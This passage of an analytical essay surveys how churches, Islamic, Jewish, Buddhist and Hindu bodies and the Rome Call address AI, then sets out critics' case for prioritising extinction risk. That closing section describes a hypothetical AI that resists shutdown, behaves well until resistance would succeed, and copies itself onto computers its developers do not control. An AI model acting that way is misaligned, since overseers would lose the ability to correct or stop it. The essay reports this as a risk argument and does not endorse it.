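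The older "mainline" Protestant denominations in the United States have mostly responded by studying the subject. The Episcopal Church's General Convention created an AI task force in 2024. The proposed text (Episcopal Church, 2024) gave it fifteen members (three bishops, six priests or deacons and six lay people), with expertise in AI, liturgy and ethics between them. Another proposal that year, the Episcopal Church's *Support Regulations on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), called for the denomination to back legal limits. The larger Evangelical Lutheran Church in America (ELCA) has a staff paper, *Issue Paper Artificial Intelligence*, that begins with worries about privacy and data collection, but its stated reason for urgency is how fast the technology is moving toward "super intelligent AI systems".

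A committee is a natural first step for a church that makes policy by vote, but it is slow. The General Convention ordinarily meets every three years, and several generations of AI systems can be released and replaced between meetings.

### Latter-day Saints and Orthodox Christians

In March 2024, The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints published guiding principles for its own use of AI, although its central leadership could have issued a sweeping document on the subject. The principles fall under four headings: spiritual connection, transparency, privacy and security, and accountability. The church promised to tell people when they are dealing with AI, to protect sacred and personal information, and to test what its systems produce. The first heading reflects the Latter-day Saint belief that God guides each person who seeks guidance. The church wants AI to support that connection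 without taking its place, so a member who asked a chatbot for an answer to prayer would have gone to the wrong source, even if the advice was good.

At the 2025 Rome summit, Gerrit W. Gong, an apostle of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, proposed a way to test the moral compass of AI programs. Other participants raised child sexual abuse, cyberattacks, financial crime and harm to relationships, according to *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith* (2025) in the Deseret News, which the church owns. In 2026 the whole coalition took up measurement with the launch of Moral Compass. The National Association of Evangelicals' *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action* says the initiative will, among other things, develop tools to assess how well AI systems match ethical and religious values. Such a test might ask a chatbot what Latter-day Saints believe about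 baptism and have Latter-day Saints grade the answer. This would be a reasonable check for bias against religion, but it would not show whether the system would help someone build a weapon.

Eastern Orthodoxy is a family of self-governing churches with no pope, and only a council could speak for all of them. The last attempt to hold one, in Crete in 2016, went ahead without the Russian church and three others, and took place before chatbots became common. Orthodox positions on AI therefore come mostly from individual leaders and conferences. The G20 Interfaith Forum lists a September 2024 warning by Patriarch Kirill of Moscow about apocalyptic risks from AI, a speech by Archbishop Makarios of Australia, and a working group on AI and theology in the Greek Orthodox Archdiocese of America. Many Orthodox churches also belong to the World Council of Churches, so its 2023 call for regulation is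 about the closest thing they have to a common request.

Orthodox theology offers a distinctive objection to technologists who promise to make people godlike by merging them with machines. It holds that humans bear God's image from the start but have to grow into his likeness through grace, prayer and self-discipline, a process called theosis, or deification. These technologists promise something Orthodox Christians already hope for, but without the grace or the effort. The objection is close to Leo's criticism of transhumanism, though it applies less obviously to everyday uses of AI such as routing trucks.

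### Whether work matters less than in Catholic teaching

The 2023 Southern Baptist resolution has sixteen clauses, nine giving reasons and seven stating what the messengers resolved. On a generous reading, two are about work. One criticizes technology developed merely for profit and efficiency, and the other observes that machines will take over tasks once reserved for humans. They make up an eighth of the clauses, about the same share that the economy and labor receive in the main section of the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*.

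Both of those clauses are among the reasons, but none of the seven resolved clauses, which set out the remedies, mentions jobs or wages. The Vatican, by contrast, asked for job security and just wages.

The 2019 evangelical statement went further than the messengers did. Its article on work counts unpaid service to others as work and rejects a life of pure leisure, even if AI makes society rich enough to afford one. Leo would probably agree with this. But the statement gives the church the first responsibility for people who lose their jobs, and only encourages employers and governments to invest in people.

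Lobbying priorities show the same pattern. Arkansas Baptist News' *ERLC issues 2026 public policy agenda* lists four areas: life, religious liberty, marriage and family, and human dignity. AI comes under human dignity, alongside children's safety online, pornography and marijuana. The NAE's three efforts on AI policy and the Latter-day Saint principles are not about employment either.

Part of the explanation is how these bodies set their agendas. Catholic social teaching began with a letter about factory workers, so a pope who writes about a new technology can draw on 135 years of doctrine on wages and unions. Southern Baptist staff work from past resolutions. The former ERLC head who described the 2023 vote in the Christian Post recalled that his staff kept a book of them, sorted by subject, to consult on whatever issue came up. Messengers have condemned pornography many times, so when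 AI began to generate it, the ERLC already had a position and could ask for a law. It had much less to draw on for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Many conservative Protestants had also distrusted the Social Gospel, the movement that tied Protestant faith to labor reform in the early twentieth century.

Beliefs about government matter too. Christians who believe God ordained the state chiefly to restrain evil can more easily ask it to ban something sinful than to help with a layoff in which nobody may have sinned. A 2026 Southern Baptist resolution praising pastors who hold a second job cites scripture's teaching on the dignity of labor, but Southern Baptists haven't connected that belief to AI policy.

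None of this holds for Protestants in general. The Church of England's motion centered on work, and parts of the ecumenical movement criticize the economy more harshly than Leo does. The World Council of Churches and partner bodies organized a consultation in South Korea on AI and inequality. Its communiqué, which Ekolist carried, called for turning technology from "the death-dealing logic of Empire" to the service of life. So the contrast is mainly between Catholic teaching and the American evangelical and Latter-day Saint texts.

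### AI and the end times

Official bodies rarely identify AI with anything in biblical prophecy, but some American pastors treat AI itself as an end-times danger. Technologists use similar language. *Building God, Fearing Doom* (Woodward 2026) describes people in Silicon Valley who expect AI to overcome death and others who expect it to end civilization.

The pastors draw mostly on the Book of Revelation, a first-century vision of the last days written by a Christian named John. In chapter 13, a beast gains authority over every nation. A second beast makes an image of the first, gives it the power to speak, and has everyone who refuses to worship it killed. Nobody can buy or sell without the beast's mark. Christians often identify the beast with the "man of sin" in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians, who sits in God's temple and claims to be God. They call this figure the Antichrist,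 a word that appears only in the letters of John.

Christians have never agreed on how to read these passages. Many scholars take the beast to be the Roman Empire or one of its emperors, which would make the prophecy mostly about John's own time. Catholic, Orthodox and many older Protestant churches read much of the book symbolically. Most modern prophecy preaching is based on dispensationalism, which spread from Britain to the United States in the nineteenth century. Dispensationalists expect a literal world ruler and a period of terrible suffering before Christ returns, so they have reason to look for signs of both in the news.

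A pastor who reads Revelation this way will most readily connect AI to the talking image, because a chatbot speaks and some people already treat it as an authority on how to live. Fabricated videos resemble the false wonders in the prophecies, and a digital payment system could cut off anyone its owner disliked. Such a pastor would want to keep AI out of worship, resist digital identity schemes and support limits on the technology. But earlier preachers identified bar codes, credit cards and implanted chips as the mark of the beast, which is a good reason to doubt the latest identification.

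Christians can also use the same material to warn against idolatry, which does not require predicting when the world will end. The Seventh-day Adventist Church grew out of a movement that expected Christ to return in 1844, but its *God, Humanity and AI* warns about worship, not the beast of Revelation. Its examples are developers who talk of creating God and ordinary people who bow to their phones more often in a day than a monk prays.

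Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, fears the people who want to stop AI. He explained his view in four private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025, which newspapers reported from recordings. Thiel expects an Antichrist to win power by talking constantly about catastrophes, including ones caused by AI, and offering a world government as protection. He relies on a verse in Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, in which people are saying "peace and safety" when sudden destruction comes. He thinks the Antichrist of this century would be someone who wants to halt science, and he mentioned the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who argues that superintelligence would kill everyone.

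Thiel and the pastors therefore want opposite policies from the same few pages of scripture. The table shows how each side can apply them.

| Passage | If AI is the danger | If global regulation is the danger |
|---|---|---|
| A ruler over every nation (Revelation 13:7) | AI lets one company or state dominate the rest | A world body created to control AI becomes a world government |
| An image that speaks and demands worship (Revelation 13:15) | People obey a machine as if it were a god | No obvious use |
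| No buying or selling without the mark (Revelation 13:17) | AI systems run identity checks and payments | Regulators license and track everyone who uses powerful computers |
| "Peace and safety" before destruction (1 Thessalonians 5:3) | Companies assure the public that their systems are safe | Officials promise safety in return for power |

The last row is the most awkward for Thiel. Paul warns against false reassurance, and a company that plays down its product's risks fits the verse at least as well as a regulator who plays them up. The row about buying and selling is awkward too, since Palantir's business is helping governments and companies combine data about people. In both cases, readers decide whom the passage describes based on their existing views of technology and government.

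Thiel's argument also depends on a claim that the Bible doesn't make, that everyone who promises safety is preparing the way for a tyrant. This doesn't follow even if a tyrant will one day promise safety. Governments have had nuclear treaties and international inspectors for more than half a century without forming a world state. A reasonable secular version of his worry is that an agency able to stop dangerous AI everywhere would need intrusive powers and might abuse them. Leo's fear of concentrated power points to the same problem. This is a reason to limit such an agency's powers, but it doesn't show that having no agency would be safer.

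Paul also mentions a force that holds back the man of sin. Theologians call it the katechon, from the Greek for "restrainer". In the lectures, Thiel named the United States as a natural candidate for both the restrainer and the Antichrist, so he seems to recognize how loosely the roles fit. A legislator who took this view seriously would still have to decide whether a particular American AI law was the work of the restrainer or the Antichrist.

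## Islamic, Jewish, Buddhist and Hindu positions

Muslim and Jewish jurists reason from law, so many of their texts on AI concern what a believer may do with it and who pays for damage it causes. Most Buddhist and Hindu statements on AI come from individual teachers and scholars.

### Islamic rulings and the aims of the law

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy is the council on Islamic jurisprudence (fiqh) of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a group of 57 states. In May 2025 it met in Doha and decided that Muslims may develop and use AI. Its *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets six conditions. A system's purpose, funding and results must be lawful, and it must bring benefit and prevent harm. It must not insult religions or their symbols, and it must protect information, rights and freedoms. It must not threaten the security of individuals, society or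 the nation. People must use it honestly and transparently, with proper documentation.

The academy followed an old maxim that things are permissible unless there is a reason to forbid them. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who objects to a technology. Many researchers who worry about catastrophic risk instead want developers to show that a powerful system is safe before they release it.

Islamic jurists often decide what counts as benefit or harm by asking what the law is for. The usual answer, which goes back to the Persian jurist al-Ghazali (d. 1111), is that it protects religion, life, intellect, family and property. Jurists also rank interests by urgency. Necessities, without which life or social order breaks down, come first, followed by needs, which relieve hardship, and then refinements. If a health ministry wanted to use AI to diagnose patients in villages without a doctor,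 the system would protect life, which is a necessity, but it would also collect intimate records. A jurist would probably permit it and require safeguards for the records. An AI companion that makes a married man less lonely but draws him away from his wife and children is a harder case, because the benefit is a need at most and the harm falls on the family.

The academy did not name the five aims in its resolution, although several of the conditions fit them. It also did not mention work, even though job losses threaten property and often families, and a well-known saying of Muhammad is that employers should pay a worker before his sweat dries. Like the Southern Baptists, the academy did not apply its religious teaching on labor to AI.

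The five aims can cover catastrophic risk, since a technology that could kill very large numbers of people threatens all of them. But jurists usually act on harms that are certain or likely and give little weight to merely imagined ones. A jurist who thought AI had a 5% chance of causing a disaster would have to decide whether that harm was likely or merely imagined, and others could reasonably disagree. A system that might escape human control would arguably fail the conditions on harm and security in the academy's resolution, but the resolution doesn't specify how likely the threat has to be or who should judge it.

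The academy also recommended a study of whether the law could grant AI legal personality, the status that lets a company own property and be a party to a lawsuit. Most Muslim jurists who have written on the question think it could not, because a machine lacks the capacity to bear duties. The question matters in practice because, if an AI system were a legal person, its developer could try to blame the system for the damage it did.

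### Muslim leaders on power and religious guidance

Ahmed Al-Tayeb has come closer to discussing catastrophe than the academy did. He is the Grand Imam of Al-Azhar, the Cairo mosque and university that many Sunni Muslims regard as their leading center of learning, and he chairs the Muslim Council of Elders, a body of scholars based in Abu Dhabi. In a May 2025 speech in Dubai, covered in the council's *The Grand Imam unveils a forthcoming global document on AI ethics* (2025), he warned that AI without ethical limits could threaten humanity itself. He asked experts and lawmakers to prevent its misuse and spoke of hegemony, exploitation and cultural domination, which suggests he was thinking more about how people might use AI than about losing control of it.

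He was more specific when he met Amina Mohammed, the UN deputy secretary-general, in June 2026. According to the Muslim Council of Elders (2026), he said that heavy reliance on AI was already weakening critical thinking and creativity and helping people appropriate the work of others. He also feared that a few people controlling the technology could decide the fate of nations. He thought the world should worry less about how far AI will advance than about "who will regulate this advancement", on what values, and who will answer for it. This is close to Leo's argument that alignment is not enough if a few people choose the values, and the two men seem to have reached their views separately.

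Al-Tayeb had begun an international document on AI ethics with Pope Francis, and it was at an advanced stage when Francis died in April 2025. More than a year later, at a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva, a senior adviser to the Muslim Council of Elders said a global charter on AI ethics, apparently the same project, was still in development. Abdallah Bin Bayyah, chair of the United Arab Emirates' fatwa council, has also called for a global ethical framework (Gulf Today, *UAE Council for Fatwa chairman seeks global ethical framework for artificial intelligence*, 2025). So has the head of the Saudi-backed Muslim World League (Arab News, *Muslim World League chief calls for ethical framework governing AI*). Governments can easily welcome an ethical framework while its prohibitions are still undecided.

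Muslim institutions have been much more specific about the danger that believers will take religious rulings from a chatbot. At a national conference in September 2023, scholars of Nahdlatul Ulama, Indonesia's largest Muslim organization, ruled that a Muslim may ask an AI system about religion but may not follow its answer as guidance, according to the Indonesian news agency Antara. In Egypt, a conference on religious guidance produced a "Cairo Charter for Fatwa and Artificial Intelligence", which Ahram Online's *Religious guidance in the age of artificial intelligence* presents as a way to govern how the technology is used. On 1 December 2026, the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk (2026) reported that the head of the country's Supreme Council for Islamic Affairs did not accept AI tools as a religious authority.

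According to Antara's *AI dan pentingnya generasi digital non radikalis*, the Indonesian scholars based their ban on the fact that nobody can yet guarantee the truth of what AI produces. That reason depends on the current quality of the technology, and would lose most of its force if a system came to make fewer mistakes about Islamic law than the average mufti (a jurist who issues fatwas). Individual scholars have offered a stronger reason that doesn't depend on accuracy. Akmal, in *Artificial Intelligence in Islamic Fatwa*, argues that AI has no intentions, moral awareness or legal responsibility, so it may search texts and sort opinions for a mufti, but the mufti has to decide. Issuing a fatwa partly means taking responsibility for someone else's conduct, which a machine can't do. The Vatican reasons similarly, insisting that a human being must answer for every decision made with AI.

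### Damage in Jewish law

Jews of different movements disagree about how far religious law binds them, but they share a long tradition of argument about liability for damage. In Exodus 21, the owner of an ox that gores someone faces a far heavier penalty if the ox had gored before and he had failed to guard it. The rabbis of the Talmud developed this into a scale. When an ox gores another man's animal, its owner pays half the damage on each of the first three occasions and all of it after that, because by then he has had fair warning. Similarly, they held that someone who lights a fire on his own land pays for what it burns if an ordinary wind spreads it, but not if the wind was exceptional.

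Jewish rules on liability for damage suit AI fairly well because they deal with things people own but cannot fully control. If a delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian, a rabbi could ask whether the company knew of earlier collisions. If a program copies itself from one network to another, he could ask whether its maker should have foreseen this, just as he would ask whether someone who lit a fire should have foreseen that the wind would spread it.

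The Mishnah, a law code from about the year 200, contains a harder precedent. In it, the Sadducees, a Jewish party, ask the rival Pharisees why a man should pay for damage done by his ox but not for damage done by his slave. The Pharisees answer that a slave has understanding. If masters were liable, a slave angered by his master could burn a neighbor's grain and the master would have to pay. Like the ox, an AI agent is property, but it can also make plans. If a court followed the rule for slaves, developers would owe less as their systems became more independent. This would give them an incentive to build such systems, which would trouble anyone worried about loss of control. The rule for oxen would avoid this, but it would make developers liable even for behavior that nobody could have predicted.

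In 2019, the Conservative Jewish movement's law committee approved a responsum by Rabbi Daniel Nevins on AI and autonomous machines. Nevins concludes that responsibility remains with human beings and that a machine cannot fulfill a religious commandment on a person's behalf. Like other responsa, his mainly advises Jews about their own conduct.

Reform Judaism is better placed to ask for laws because its congregations and rabbis vote on public policy resolutions, and its Religious Action Center in Washington lobbies on them. They can write a resolution without relying on Talmudic rules about damage done by oxen. They can cite the belief that people are made in God's image, or the prophets' demand for justice, and then ask Congress to act, as American rabbis did for decades on labor law.

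Haredi Jews, often called ultra-Orthodox, tend not to ask legislatures to act on AI. Many Haredi communities already require filters on phones and computers, and some rabbis have extended the restrictions to AI. In 2023 rabbis of the Skver Hasidic community, which is centered on a village north of New York City, banned their followers from using AI at all, to protect the faith and the community's separateness. An unfiltered chatbot can bring in material that a filter would have blocked. It can also spare a student the effort of working through a page of Talmud, and in these communities that effort is a large part of the reason for studying. Such a ban may change daily life for thousands of people without calling for any legislation.

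### The golem

The golem, an artificial man that a Jewish sage makes from earth, is the closest these traditions come to a story about loss of control. In the Talmud, the scholar Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to him, gets no answer, concludes that he is not human and tells him to return to dust. In the early eighteenth century, Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi decided that a golem could not count toward the ten people needed for public prayer.

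Zeira's test, which was whether a being could reply when spoken to, no longer works because chatbots can reply. Jews who want to deny that AI is a person need a different reason, such as its lack of a soul or its inability to accept commandments.

Later versions of the story are about danger. In the best-known one, Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague makes a golem to defend the city's Jews, and it runs wild until he disables it. In another, set in Poland, the golem keeps growing. Its maker can stop it by erasing one letter from the word *emet*, "truth", on its forehead, which leaves *met*, "dead". He waits until he can barely reach the letter, and when he erases it, the clay falls and crushes him. An AI researcher could use this second version almost unchanged to explain why a developer should test the off switch while a system is still weak.

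The story is folklore, however, and no rabbi can derive a ruling from it alone. A legal argument about catastrophic risk would more likely start from the duty to save life, which overrides nearly every other commandment, including the Sabbath, even when the danger is uncertain. That looks more favorable to those who fear extinction than the usual Islamic treatment of doubtful harms. But rabbis have limited the duty. Ezekiel Landau, an eighteenth-century rabbi of Prague, allowed an autopsy only if it could help a patient who was already sick, because otherwise people could justify almost anything by its possible use to some future patient. Opponents of a pause in AI development could argue on the same grounds that the victims of a future catastrophe are too hypothetical for the duty to apply. Supporters could reply that the patients a delayed medicine might have saved are hypothetical too.

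### Buddhist and Hindu teaching

Nobody can set a position on AI for all Buddhists, but the teachings most of them share suggest how they might describe its harms. The Buddha taught that suffering arises from craving and from ignorance about how things are. An app that learns what keeps a teenager scrolling feeds her craving, and for a Buddhist this is harmful even if she enjoys it and no one has lied to her. The first remedy is restraint, by both the user and the company that profits.

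Buddhist ethics is stricter about weapons. Its first precept forbids killing living beings, and a person who orders a killing breaks it as much as the person who carries it out. Early texts also list the arms trade among the occupations a lay follower should avoid. Using a machine that picks its own targets would therefore not relieve anyone of blame. The general who deployed it intended the deaths, and Buddhists base moral responsibility mostly on intention. It is less clear whether an engineer is to blame after writing navigation software for civilian use and later finding it in a missile.

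Individual thinkers have gone further. The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom has argued in a book on AI ethics that developers should judge a system partly by whether it helps to reduce suffering. The British economist E. F. Schumacher, who was not a Buddhist authority, wrote in the 1960s that in Buddhist thinking a job should develop a person's abilities and teach them to cooperate with others, as well as produce goods. His account of work is close to the Vatican's. The Dalai Lama, in conversations with scientists published in 1992, declined to rule out that a stream of consciousness could enter a computer. If one ever did, the machine would be a being that could suffer, and the precept against harm would protect it. The Vatican's view that even AGI would "remain functional" excludes this possibility.

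Hinduism has no founder, common creed or central office. Hindus may seek guidance from the head of a monastery, a family priest or a guru, and those authorities don't answer to one another. The two ideas that matter most here are *ahimsa*, the principle of not harming living beings, and *dharma*, which covers duty and right order. What dharma requires depends partly on a person's role, so a doctor who uses AI has duties to a patient that the seller of the software does not have.

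The two ideas can conflict, as they do in the *Bhagavad Gita*. Arjuna sees relatives and teachers in the opposing army and does not want to fight. The god Krishna tells him to do his duty as a warrior without attachment to the results. A Hindu could use this to defend a soldier's use of AI weapons in a just war. But Arjuna hesitates, asks questions and finally chooses, and an autonomous weapon removes the person who could do any of that. Krishna also asks people to act to hold the world together, and a Hindu argument about catastrophic risk could reasonably start there.

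Hinduism also has a counterpart to the golem. The demon Bhasmasura wins from the god Shiva the power to turn anyone to ash by touching their head, and immediately tries to use it on Shiva, who has to flee. The god Vishnu tricks the demon into touching his own head. The story illustrates loss of control better than most because Shiva could not take the power back, but it is a story people tell rather than any institution's policy.

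### The Rome Call for AI Ethics

Buddhist and Hindu leaders have taken a formal position on AI mainly by signing the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that advises popes on bioethics, drafted it with the Italian government, and technology companies including Microsoft and IBM collaborated, according to Religion News Service's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative* (2024). The first signers, on 28 February 2020, were the academy's president, executives of Microsoft and IBM, the head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and an Italian minister.

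Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) reproduces the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which has sections on ethics, education and rights. The signers promote "algor-ethics", or building ethical principles into a system from the start of its design. They want a "duty of explanation", so that people can learn the logic and purpose of algorithms that affect them. They also want new regulation for riskier technologies such as facial recognition, and they want people to know when they are dealing with a machine.

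The six principles are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. The full text requires AI systems to be explainable "in principle", while the shorter summary below it requires them to be "understandable to all". Hardly any current chatbot meets the summary's standard, but a company could claim to meet the full text's standard without explaining anything.

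Jewish and Muslim leaders joined the Rome Call for AI Ethics at a Vatican ceremony in January 2023. The RenAIssance Foundation, which exists to promote the Call, describes the ceremony in *AI Ethics* (2023) as a commitment by the three Abrahamic religions. The secretary general of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace participated, according to the USCCB's *North Star*. The Archbishop of Canterbury endorsed the Call in 2024 (Vatican News, 2024). In July of that year, sixteen new signers from eleven religions met at Hiroshima's Peace Memorial Park. AFP's *Eastern religions join call for ethical AI* (2024) mentions Buddhist, Sikh and Shinto groups, and the organizers' press release adds Hindus and Baha'is.

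The Holy See Press Office's release *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) cites a Pew Research Center figure that 85% of the world's people identify with a religion, and describes the Rome Call as "representative of most people on the planet". The figure doesn't support that claim, because most of the signers had no power to commit their traditions, and most Buddhists and Hindus have probably never heard of the document.

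The new signatories since then have been companies, including Qualcomm in June 2025 and later Salesforce. In November 2026 the academy and the Abu Dhabi forum signed an agreement to work more closely on AI ethics, according to the RenAIssance Foundation's *Pontifical Academy for Life and Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace* (2026).

### What survives in a shared text

The Rome Call avoids theology. It takes its statement on dignity from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and does not mention God. Andrea Ciucci, the Catholic priest who helped to coordinate the Hiroshima meeting, told Religion News Service that if the religions sat down to discuss theology "we will never get out of it alive". Both a Buddhist who denies that there is a creator and an atheist at IBM can sign a statement on equal dignity.

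Such a text gains signers, but it may contain little that a secular committee would not have written. In a small study consistent with this, *Bringing Religious Values Into Design*, Conwill, Levis Scheirer and colleagues (2026) asked eight theologians and eight software engineers with little religious affiliation to match principles of Catholic social teaching to designs for social media and chatbots. The two groups often answered alike, though the theologians understood the principles more broadly. Participants chose from a prepared list of designs, which probably made agreement more likely. If the result holds more widely, religious leaders contribute more authority than ideas to principles like these, which may be part of why some AI companies now consult them.

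Work also received little attention. The introduction to the Rome Call mentions supporting human beings and not gradually replacing them, but the document includes no request for jobs, wages or retraining. A promotional preface says that AI should not have the replacement of workers as its sole aim, which would rule out very little. The signers said nothing about catastrophe or loss of control, even at Hiroshima, where they emphasized what AI could do for peace. Rabbi Eliezer Simcha Weiss of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel's interfaith commission said that AI "strengthens our faith in God".

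The later signers did not negotiate the joint text. They accepted a document from early 2020, nearly three years before the release of ChatGPT, when few religious leaders were thinking about superintelligence. Their signatures are evidence of what they found acceptable, but not of what they would have written themselves. The absence of catastrophe from the text is therefore only weak evidence that the subject is too divisive for a joint statement.

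The Christian and Jewish statement from the 2025 Rome summit borrows three requirements from the Rome Call, but it also includes the red line on superintelligence and appeals openly to the image of God. Its Jewish signers included Micah Goodman of the Shalom Hartman Institute and Rabbi David Bashevkin, as Christian Daily reported. Leaders of two traditions could therefore agree on a condition for the most powerful systems without setting aside their theology. One explanation is that two traditions with a shared scripture have less to give up than eleven. Other possible explanations are that the statement is five years newer than the Rome Call, that its signers acted as individual leaders, and that a single group, the American Security Foundation, organized both the summit and the text, according to EPPC (2025), a conservative think tank whose president signed the statement. The group's founder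 told the Deseret News that AI was "currently the greatest threat to religious freedom", so fear of extinction was not the only concern behind the summit.

These traditions have found it easier to agree on war. The organizers of the Hiroshima meeting presented a separate appeal for an end to all armed conflict. Religions for Peace's *Forging Paths for Shared Sacred Flourishing* (2026), a briefing for an interfaith council meeting in Mauritius, begins with record military spending and warns about weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Interfaith language also appears in appeals on AI and nuclear weapons, such as the declaration in Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026). Each of these traditions has old teachings about killing that it can apply without first settling what intelligence is. Even so, the Mauritius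 briefing leaves the meaning of "meaningful human control" as a question for discussion, although a ban would need a definition. Its intended outcomes are dialogue, awareness and cooperation.

The table compares the traditions by their main official texts where these exist. For Buddhism and Hinduism it gives widely shared teachings instead.

| Tradition or text | Leading harm | Reason given | Remedy | Place of work | Place of catastrophe |
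|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic | People valued by output; power in few hands | Image of God | Oversight, slower pace, just wages, ban on autonomous weapons | Large | One paragraph in 2025; AGI absent from the encyclical |
| Southern Baptist | Pornography; people defined by abilities | Image of God | Careful use; ban on pornography | Two clauses, no remedy | None; trust in God's plan |
| National Association of Evangelicals | Harm to children and vulnerable people | Image of God | State laws, limits on chatbots | Not a stated priority | President signed the red line on superintelligence |
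| World Council of Churches, Church of England | Technology without rules; loss of work | Responsibility to God; dignity of work | Swift regulation | Central for the Church of England | General warnings of great damage |
| Latter-day Saint | AI in place of God's guidance | God guides each person | Disclosure, privacy, testing | Absent from the principles | Absent from the principles |
| Orthodox | False promise of godlike humans | Growth into God's likeness | No common request beyond regulation | Small | Patriarch Kirill's warning |
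| Islamic | False religious guidance; control by a few | Benefit and harm under Islamic law | Conditions on use; a global charter | Absent from the academy's resolution | Al-Tayeb's general warning |
| Jewish | Damage nobody answers for; for Haredim, loss of faith | Law of damages; protection of the community | Human responsibility; Haredi bans | Mostly in separate teaching on labor | Golem story; some leaders signed the red line |
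| Buddhist | Craving and killing | Suffering; non-harm | Restraint, right livelihood | Part of right livelihood | No common position |
| Hindu | Violence and neglect of duty | Non-harm; dharma | Duties that depend on role | Part of duty | No common position |
| Rome Call | Bias, exclusion, unexplained decisions | Human rights | Six principles, some regulation | In passing | None |

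## The case for putting catastrophe and loss of control first

The main religious traditions rank AI's harms differently, but none puts human extinction first. Several critics of *Magnifica Humanitas* think it should come first. They argue that AI companies are trying to build superintelligence and that nobody knows how to keep a system more capable than any human under control. If such a system killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. They fault the pope for writing 17 paragraphs on work and none on this risk.

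### From superintelligence to extinction

The companies are fairly open about what they want to build. Transformer complains that Leo never engages with their view that they are developing "not just tools, but a new species". Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI* reports that at a Vatican meeting in October 2026, the MIT researcher Max Tegmark quoted AI chief executives who had predicted that "AI will be in charge, not humans". Tegmark chairs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The executives' predictions are good evidence of what the companies are attempting, but only weak evidence that they will succeed, because executives have commercial reasons to exaggerate.

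The argument about control starts from the fact that developers "cultivate" AI, as Leo puts it, and can't be sure that a system has the goals they intended. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. People can shut down a weak system that resists, but one much better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking might behave well until resistance would succeed, or copy itself to computers its developers don't control. It could do this without hating anyone, since an AI that runs a chemical plant as productively as possible has the same reason to prevent interruptions as one that wants power for its own sake.

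A guest commentary from RUSI, a British defense research institute, compares this with the first atomic bomb test. Scientists had feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. AI scientists who warn about superintelligence have no such reassurance, and see "no technical means in sight" for controlling systems more intelligent than people. The comparison is a little unfair, because the bomb's designers had well-tested physics to calculate with, while nobody has equations for how a superintelligence would behave. Without such a calculation, people don't know how large the danger is, and the critics consider that reason enough not to build one.

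Extinction also differs from other harms because no one can repair it. Factories had injured workers for generations by the time Leo XIII wrote in 1891, but governments could still pass laws to protect the workers' children. The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99% of people, because survivors could rebuild, whereas extinction would prevent every later generation from existing.

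How much weight the risk of extinction deserves depends on its probability. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years at more than 10%, as Mares (2026) reports in *Pope Leo XIV says he's not losing sleep over AI apocalypse fears*. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance means 800 million expected deaths. A one-in-a-thousand chance means 8 million, not far below the number of soldiers who died in the First World War. A one-in-a-million chance means 8,000, and many existing harms would then come first. Hubinger's figure is an informed judgment because there are no past cases from which to measure a rate. The critics' argument would also hold at a lower probability than his.

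People who put catastrophe first also ask for different laws. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organizations to warn about superintelligence, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI but let people keep using current, safe applications. A reader of *Transformer* thought Pope Leo had written an encyclical about data sovereignty and water, and asked whether the head of an AI company would rather receive that or one insisting that no leading model go on sale without independent testing.

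### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, likes much of the encyclical and hopes the Catholic Church will join a wider alliance against reckless AI companies. But in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, he calls the omission of existential risk the encyclical's worst flaw, because readers may conclude that the danger is too remote to matter. He traces the omission to paragraph 99, where Leo writes that AI systems "merely imitate certain functions of human intelligence". Someone who believes this may easily assume that AI could never challenge humanity's position.

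Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reads the paragraph much the same way in *RTMH*. He says Leo rules out AI minds almost without argument and implies that AI will always be a mere tool, so Leo does not have to discuss existential risk. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, wanted the Church to consider how people should respond as AI overtakes them in intelligence. He did not want the pope to say that AI has feelings or a soul.

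Whether AI is an instrument or an agent affects which rules would work. RUSI's commentary describes a nuclear weapon as "an instrument rather than an agent", since it cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down. If AI is also an instrument, there is a human user behind every harm, and rules for users may be enough. Leo's rules for war take this approach, since he wants an identifiable person to answer for every lethal decision. But making an officer responsible for a system doesn't help if the officer can't stop it.

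But a pope can deny that AI understands anything and still consider it dangerous. The Vatican's 2025 document *Antiqua et Nova* denies that AI has "the ability to think" and also warns about a threat to the survival of humanity. Leo could have kept paragraph 99 word for word and added a similar warning, so the doctrine alone doesn't explain his silence. Häggström may be right that the doctrine makes the danger easy to overlook, but that is a guess about how Leo and his drafters were thinking.

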